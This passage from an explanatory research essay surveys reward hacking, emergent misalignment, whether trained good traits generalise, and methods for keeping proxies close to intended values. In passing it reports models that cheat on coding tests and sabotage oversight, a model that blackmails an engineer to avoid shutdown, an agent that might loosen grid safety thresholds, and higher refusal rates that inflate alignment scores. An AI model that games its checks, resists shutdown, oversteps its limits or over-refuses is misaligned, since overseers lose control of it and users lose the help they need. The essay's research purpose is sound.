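Jose and Stastny also tried to change that meaning in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's responses then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, and rated its own cheating more highly. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the ordinary cheating models, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55, so its earlier responses about cheating were a poor guide to how further training would affect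 it.

Other attempts have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat, but misalignment rates were low and the error bars were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning cheated without becoming severely misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making models generally malicious. Cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but these results don't suggest that it usually does.

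### Rewarding good traits

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) is the most thorough test of whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. It covers fifteen traits. Several concern honesty and oversight: truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, accepting correction, and reaching goals without quietly breaking rules. Others concern fairness and power, such as protecting the weaker party, resisting rule by prestige, and applying standards that would look fair if the parties swapped places. The list also includes planning for what could go wrong, keeping future options open, protecting people's safety and dignity, reading the user's real situation, and staying calm but firm in a conflict. The remaining traits are practical ones, namely packing useful help into a short reply, taking limited initiative,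 and exploring alternatives before settling on one.

A language model generated conversations that tested each trait in twelve domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing, and wrote criteria for a good reply. In one example, someone writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the chatbot cited earlier is real. The criteria reward a clear retraction and penalise invented citations. The researchers trained one model with 5% of its usual reinforcement learning data replaced by such conversations, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

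On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and the score for truthfulness rose from 0.371 to 0.542. These gains show only that the model learned what it was taught. Tests that other people had designed, or that OpenAI already used for other purposes, produced more interesting results.

| What the 5% contained | Where the researchers tested it | Result against the baseline |
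|---|---|---|
| All traits in all domains | 53 outside evaluations | 44 better (30 significantly), 3 significantly worse |
| The same without health or science | 10 health and mental-health evaluations | Gains across the set |
| Health conversations only | 19 non-health evaluations | 17 better (14 significantly), 1 significantly worse |
| All traits' conversations, but rewards for general helpfulness | 10 representative evaluations | No significant gain on any |

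The average gain over the 53 evaluations was 9.1 percentage points. The health-only model provides the clearest evidence that gains spread beyond the topic of training. It improved on tests of deception and of cheating at programming, although the conversations that set it apart from the baseline were all about health. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

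The helpfulness control used the same conversations and changed only what the grader rewarded. Rewarding the traits produced seven significant gains on the same ten evaluations, so discussing difficult situations doesn't alone explain the improvement.

Part of the trait-trained model's advantage over the baseline could come from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

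However, seven of those 20 evaluations tested the trained traits. The average gain was about 0.06 on the other 13, and close to zero on tests of scheming, deceptive reasoning and compliance with OpenAI's rules. Refusals may therefore account for much of any improvement on those tests. Refusing can be the right response to a request for deception, but it is more limited than learning to do the task honestly.

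The trait-trained model also improved at software engineering, from 23.4% to 30.5% on one benchmark, which suggests that some of what it learned was general carefulness. Its gains were smaller on the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, averaging 3.6 points, although it did better on 14 of them.

### How long the good behaviour lasts

The researchers then tried to undo the good behaviour by instructing both models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to instructions to be a good adviser, so the training had not simply made the model harder to steer.

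Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice. Scores on a broad set of alignment questions then fell by 0.46 in the comparison model and by only 0.07 in the trait-trained one. But the comparison model was a copy from before reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change. Repeating the test with the equally trained baseline would show whether the trait training itself made the difference.

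Every result in the study is also a score on a proxy. The evaluations mostly reward behaviour that researchers in the same field consider good, so a reward-seeking model could also score well on them. Graders also make errors. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge's ratings of evilness had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. Agreement among 53 tests is better evidence than a high score on one, but the advantage shrinks if the tests miss the same problems.

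### A weak correlation among tests

If one underlying goodness produced all these scores, a model that did well on one test should tend to do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107, where 1 means that two tests ranked the models identically and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Randomly shuffling the scores almost always gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is probably not due to chance. Adjusting for general ability reduced the average correlation to 0.063.

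A simple model gives a sense of how weak this is. Suppose that each test score, scaled to have a variance of 1, is

$$X_i = \lambda F + e_i$$

where $F$ is a goodness factor that all the tests share, also with a variance of 1, and $e_i$ is whatever is specific to test $i$. The correlation between any two tests is then $\lambda^2$, which is also the share of each test's variance that $F$ explains. An average of 0.107 would mean that shared goodness explains only about 11% of the differences between models on a typical test. Noisy tests would hide some of the relationship, and 13 models from one company may be too similar to reveal it fully.

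Scores for the beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and at 0.84 with a test of deception. But two tests of cheating meant to measure the same thing were not strongly correlated with each other. The data fit a few overlapping groups of traits better than a single general trait of goodness.

A weak correlation across existing models is compatible with the health-only result, because those models differ in many ways at once. For example, a developer may have trained one model to avoid flattery and another to avoid cheating. The health-only experiment changed one thing and measured the effect, so it is better evidence about what training can do.

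In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how a general safety score can hide differences in what a model has learned. They began with a small model that gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time, and trained copies of it, each on safe replies revised under one of four constitutions. The constitutions based ethics on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to human authority. Copies trained only on requests about harassment, or only on requests about illegal acts, still became much safer in general. Even in the least improved copy, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points.

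The researchers then asked the copies whether they agreed with 360 ethical statements. Copies trained on consequences mostly leaned towards utilitarian statements and those trained on duties towards rule-based ones, although the pattern was less clear for obedience. A utilitarian and a believer in strict duties will both refuse to help with harassment, but they may disagree about whether to lie to a frightened patient. If a safety test includes only cases where all reasonable ethical views lead to the same answer, a developer can't use it to predict which view the model will follow where they differ.

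### Whether good traits form a cluster

People who are hopeful about these results think good traits form a cluster that training can reach. On this view, human writing contains many honest characters who are also fair and considerate, so rewarding some of these traits makes the others more likely. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that good behaviour may depend on relatively few underlying tendencies. This resembles Boyd's idea of goods that sustain one another, except that the cluster would lie in what the model has learned about people.

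Some also argue that an AI system might come to care about others if its training rewards cooperation and punishes betrayal. They reason that human minds developed under similar pressures: actually caring about others is a reliable way to win the trust of people who can detect cheats, and most people are not sociopaths. Such a system could be kind even if it did not share human tastes in art or humour.

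Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and raise more children. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that it is only one of many ways to get those benefits. A reputation for honesty could also have provided them, as could a mind whose intentions others could easily read. Training an AI system to cooperate might therefore produce one of these traits instead of kindness.

Many details of human kindness could also have been different, such as how far people adopt one another's aims, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares thinks that a mind with different details would probably not be kind in any way people would recognise. Human empathy may depend on using the same mental processes to imagine others' pain as to feel one's own, and an AI system might lack this overlap. Even a system that acquired some kindness could lose it by reflecting. For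 example, if it noticed that it was kind only to people it could see, it might resolve the inconsistency by ceasing to be kind to anyone.

This is a strong argument against expecting a mind to become kind just because it grows up among others. It is weaker for language models, which can learn many of the details of human kindness from what people have written and use them to predict what a kind person would do, without having evolved as humans did. It is harder to establish whether that knowledge determines how the model acts.

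Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky address this question on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a reply titled *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They accept that emergent misalignment is mildly good news, because it suggests that training a model to behave well in one way could improve its behaviour in others. They expect this to make relatively weak AI systems more useful.

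But they doubt that the "goodness" direction inside a model matches actual goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. It could work well in ordinary conversations and still lead to terrible outcomes if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, applied to something the model has learned rather than a written score.

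They also distinguish having a concept of goodness from being driven by it. Their example is ChatGPT, which says that people should not encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourages them. Jose and Stastny's experiment supports this distinction, since cheating made their model worse even though the model had a favourable opinion of cheating. The OpenAI study provides some evidence against the distinction, because its model changed how it handled programming tasks as well as what it said about ethics.

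Evans's position lies between the two. He expects the effects of narrow good training to spread much as those of bad training do, but he points out that developers need much more from good training. Almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a particular kind of good behaviour with very few exceptions. If a billion people use a chatbot, serious misbehaviour in one case in a thousand would affect many of them.

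### Evidence that would divide the two sides

Both sides accept that good behaviour can spread between tasks in current models, so more results of that kind won't do much to settle the disagreement. Training a model on a single trait and measuring the others would be more informative. OpenAI limited its health-only model to one subject, but not to one trait. Researchers could reward a model only for truthfulness and test whether it also becomes kinder, provided that people judged kindness by what helped the user and not by warm wording. Training for warmth made models less accurate, but warmth is only a sign of kindness, so that result is weak evidence against the idea that good traits cluster together.

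Researchers could test the worry about consensus by training a model only on text written before some date, then asking it about claims that most experts rejected at the time but later evidence confirmed. If trait training made the model weigh the evidence better, even against majority opinion, that would suggest it had learned something closer to truthfulness than to respectability. If it only made the model repeat the consensus more politely, that would give Yudkowsky and Soares a good example of a direction that differs from truthfulness itself.

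Researchers could test the motives of both trait-trained and ordinary models with the method that measured reward-seeking in o3. A model that cared about users should keep helping them whatever it believed its graders wanted. Researchers could also strengthen the traits far beyond the usual amount and have people check whether good behaviour continues to improve or eventually gets worse.

Testing Soares's argument about the origins of kindness would require a different experiment, in which agents learn to cooperate without training on any human writing. If they still helped one another when nobody could punish them or find out what they had done, kindness would seem less likely to be an accident of human history. If they stopped helping, they would probably have learned only to protect their reputations.

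Repeating these experiments on successively more capable models would show whether the good behaviour becomes more or less robust as ability grows, although it wouldn't show directly how a superintelligence would behave. If the behaviour held up better in each new generation, even when graders rewarded something else, that would considerably strengthen the case for the cluster. If more capable models increasingly behaved well only where they expected a reward for it, Yudkowsky and Soares's objection would look right.

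## Ways to keep a proxy close to the value

Developers can't wait for researchers to settle how far good behaviour generalises. In the meantime, they can optimise the score less aggressively, keep the model close to behaviour they already know, make the score a better measure of the value, or teach the model the reasons behind the score.

### Stopping early

When a model is overoptimised against a proxy, the value the proxy stands for rises before it falls, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would keep the gains. The peak is hard to find because the developer can't measure the value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

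A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every policy is then a point in a space, and every reward is a direction in that space. The angle θ between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of the set of possible policies and has to turn and follow it. Each turn points its path further from the proxy's direction, and after one of them the true reward may start to fall.

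Suppose that the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies θ away on the other side, so the step can't lower it as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. That is the same as

$$\cos\varphi \ge \sin\theta$$

The left side is how fast the step raises the proxy, as a share of the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30°, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half that rate.

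Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths. Without the early-stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. The loss is this large because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if most would keep rising.

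The guarantee also depends on the angle θ, and a developer who assumes too small a value can end up no better off than one who did not stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but trustworthy measure, such as expert judgement. That seems feasible for truthfulness, where experts can check a sample of answers, but much less so for kindness.

Neth considers the simpler rule of optimising until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires no angle, but somebody has to notice that the value is falling. The harm may appear only after a delay, or the decline may have an unrelated cause. The rule also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off. People may also see signs of trouble and not stop, as when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

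### Picking at random from the best

Another way to limit optimisation is to avoid always choosing the top-scoring answer, because the largest scoring errors tend to be at the very top of a ranking. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a "quantilizer" for this purpose. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

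Suppose a chatbot's ordinary replies have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is accurate for nearly all of them. But one reply in 10,000 dismisses a symptom that needs emergency care. Its value is −100, but it gets the highest score because it is so reassuring.

| Replies to pick from | Chance of the dangerous reply | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 0.49 |
| Top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.85 |
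| Top 1% | 1 in 100 | −0.01 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 in 10 | −9.10 |
| Highest-scoring only | Certain | −100 |

Picking from the top 10% of replies improves the average reply considerably, but picking from the top 1% is worse than not selecting at all. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of ordinary actions as ranked by the proxy, makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. Its expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of ordinary actions, even if nobody knows in advance which replies are dangerous. That limit is 10 times the ordinary harm for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

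However, ordinary behaviour must already be very safe. If one ordinary reply in 100 were dangerous, up to one in ten of the top 10% could be dangerous. The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that picks from the top 10% three times can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that there must also be a limit to how much the score can underrate an action. Otherwise, a few hugely underrated actions could make ordinary behaviour look safe on average even though the top-scoring actions were terrible, and quantilizing would lose its advantage over imitating people.

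Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to travel forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned, so an agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers by the designer's real standard in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, on the hopping task, clearly beat an agent that imitated all the human demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of their advantage over maximisers therefore seems to have come from copying people.

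Best-of-N selection has a similar built-in limit, and researchers have tried to soften the selection further. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the number of candidates at random. In theory, this comes very close to the best possible balance between a high score and a small KL divergence, and leaves the developer only one setting to tune. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a soft version on models that control robots. The system picked at random from 75 candidate actions, favouring those with high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. No single setting was best on both of the study's measures for every type of scoring error, and the researchers called the benefit modest.

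### Limiting capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a general case for limiting the competence of AI systems that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, because that competence creates the risk of catastrophe. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so a very capable agent might loosen the thresholds and rewrite the simulator, which would risk a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would pose little of this risk because it would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

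They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe alternatives the agent needs because most outcomes turn out to be unreachable. They think the total is often impossibly large, since describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes.

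The bound depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose true value has a maximum of 1, safety requires an average of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.001, and even the easiest outcome to reach is available only one time in a million. The formula then gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which developers could easily supply. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extension allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so they probably generalise much better than that.

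The paper's more hopeful result is Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure do better than a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, however little information the designer can convey. In the quantilizer example, the right level was around the top 10%, but the theorem doesn't help a developer find the right level. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capability sacrifices some of the good a system could do.

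### Staying close to known behaviour

Developers usually choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* calls this behaviour the base policy, and says a system is reward hacking if training on the proxy makes it do worse than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But in a traffic simulation, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars trying to join it waited.

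No normal driver stops on a slip road indefinitely. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who wrote the paper, therefore penalise policies for doing things that are rare under the base policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let $\Delta M$ and $\Delta G$ be the gains in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. They prove that

$$\Delta G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta M - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

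where $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. If the correlation is 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with a divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. The same proxy gain with a divergence of 4 guarantees nothing, because the right side is then −0.25.

The usual KL penalty averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the original one. The chi-squared penalty averages the ratio minus one. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as 6.9 under KL and 999 under chi-squared.

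This difference helps against the heavy-tailed errors that can make a KL penalty ineffective. In the earlier example, a policy gained about 10 points of reward from one rare, vastly overrated answer, at a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Its chi-squared divergence would be about a million. The penalty uses the square root of that, about 1,000, so it would outweigh the gain in reward unless the proxy was almost perfect.

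Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer to penalise a policy for bringabout different situations from the base policy, not just for making different choices. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step makes similar choices, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. The table compares the methods by true reward, where higher is better.

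| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on choices | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices | −1.15 | −47.6 | As above |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. For insulin, penalising choices alone didn't improve on the base policy, while penalising situations as well reduced the loss by a third. A KL penalty on both did almost as well (−48.9), so chi-squared was not the main reason for the improvement. For the chatbot, which gave single replies, penalising choices alone is equivalent to penalising both, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Chatbots that hold long conversations or use tools may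 benefit more from penalising situations, since small changes in each reply can add up.

The comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer couldn't choose the strength that way. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

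*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adjusts the reward model's score instead of the policy, subtracting a penalty when an answer is unlike those the language model typically gives. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for strange ones, but it would also penalize an answer that was unusual because it was exceptionally good.

All these methods preserve the faults of the behaviour they start from. If the base model flatters its users, a penalty for moving away from that model will help keep the flattery.

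### Combining and replacing proxies

A developer can also make the score harder to exploit by training several reward models and trusting an answer only if they agree. Suppose three reward models give a falsely soothing reply scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and all give a careful one 0.7. The first model's scores alone would favour the soothing reply, but both the average and the lowest score favour the careful one. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles help reduce overoptimisation.

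An ensemble of reward models catches errors only when they differ between its members. If every model learned from people who liked being flattered, they will all reward flattery. Neth similarly objects that any set of proxies can still leave out features that nobody knows how to measure.

Another option is to change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest repeatedly updating it to cover the two features where an extra unit of resources would currently add the most and the least value, while holding the rest constant. If the recommendation website in their example had plenty of advertising revenue but little community well-being, the next proxy would cover those two, and the system would trade some revenue for well-being. They prove that this leads to the best achievable state if their compactness condition holds.

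Neth objects that the method requires someone to measure every feature, including those the designers left out because they couldn't measure them, and how much each one currently adds to the true value. The method also has to hold the remaining features constant, which is difficult if nobody can observe them. These objections seem decisive against the guarantee, but not against changing proxies in general. A developer who learns that a rubric rewards long answers can correct it without measuring everything else.

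Marklund and colleagues similarly recommend that the system keep learning what people want as it works. For instance, it could ask the energy company before loosening a safety threshold. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every case, but the system has to recognise which cases to ask about, and the person answering has to understand what it proposes to do.

### Keeping some measures out of training

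To notice that a proxy has failed, developers need other evidence about the value. They can get it from measures they never train on. For example, a developer could train a chatbot on immediate ratings and ask a sample of users a month later whether its advice had helped. If the ratings rose while a smaller share of users said the advice had helped, the developer would have reason to stop training.

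In Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment", a model acting as an agent in a fictional company could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did so after training on invented situations that offered similar temptations. But in situations far from that training, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was accurate for situations like those in the tests, but it had become a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

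Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* recommends training on data that look very different from the test. If the test score still improves, the improvement is more likely to extend to untested situations.

Held-out measures gradually lose this advantage if developers keep using them to choose between versions of a model, because choosing is itself a form of optimisation. They are also still proxies, as Anthropic noted about Petri, an automated test of misbehaviour, in a report on alignment research done by AI agents. A held-out measure is most useful when its errors differ from those of the training score, so a second AI judge that also overrates confident prose would add little.

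### Giving reasons in place of lists

The methods so far control how a developer uses a score, but many different rules can fit the same scores. Explaining the purpose of good behaviour might make a model more likely to learn the intended rule. Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response (Nolan, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic argued that models need to understand these reasons to use good judgement in new situations.

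A few firm rules remain, such as the ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). According to The Decoder, rigid rules now apply only to such absolute prohibitions. This division makes sense. Given McDowell's argument, short lists will probably misjudge some cases of kindness, and a model that knows why sympathy matters is more likely to recognise when someone wants just the facts. With biological weapons, a rule that is occasionally too strict does little harm compared with a model that accepts a clever argument for an exception.

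Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic had already compared short and long lists of principles in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless and stopped expressing a desire for power, although the principle didn't mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. The general principle relied on what the models already knew about human welfare. The new constitution relies on that knowledge too, but also explains how the model should apply it.

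More recent experiments test whether adding reasons to training examples helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave better in situations like the blackmail test. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behaviour alone reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

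The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the model also did better on a broader automated assessment of alignment. This is the stronger result, because giving advice is quite different from resisting the temptation to blackmail someone. The first comparison is harder to interpret, since examples with reasoning contain more text as well as more reasons.

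Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that explanations affect what a model learns from examples. Before the usual training on good behaviour, they trained models on invented documents discussing a "model spec", a written description of how a model should behave. Two models that then received the same training on behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced agentic misalignment.

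Giving a model reasons doesn't always have the intended effect, though. The model given Jose and Stastny's documents praising cheating ended up more misaligned, not less, once it learned to cheat. Those documents presented bad behaviour as benign, while Anthropic's explained good behaviour, so explanations may work best when they agree with what training rewards.

Explanations can also become a proxy. Azar reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to rank responses, so a grader still has to judge how well each response follows it. If the grader rewards thoughtful reasoning, a model may learn to produce it whether or not it guides what the model does. Testing for this requires situations where the model can act against its stated reasons and expects nobody to check.
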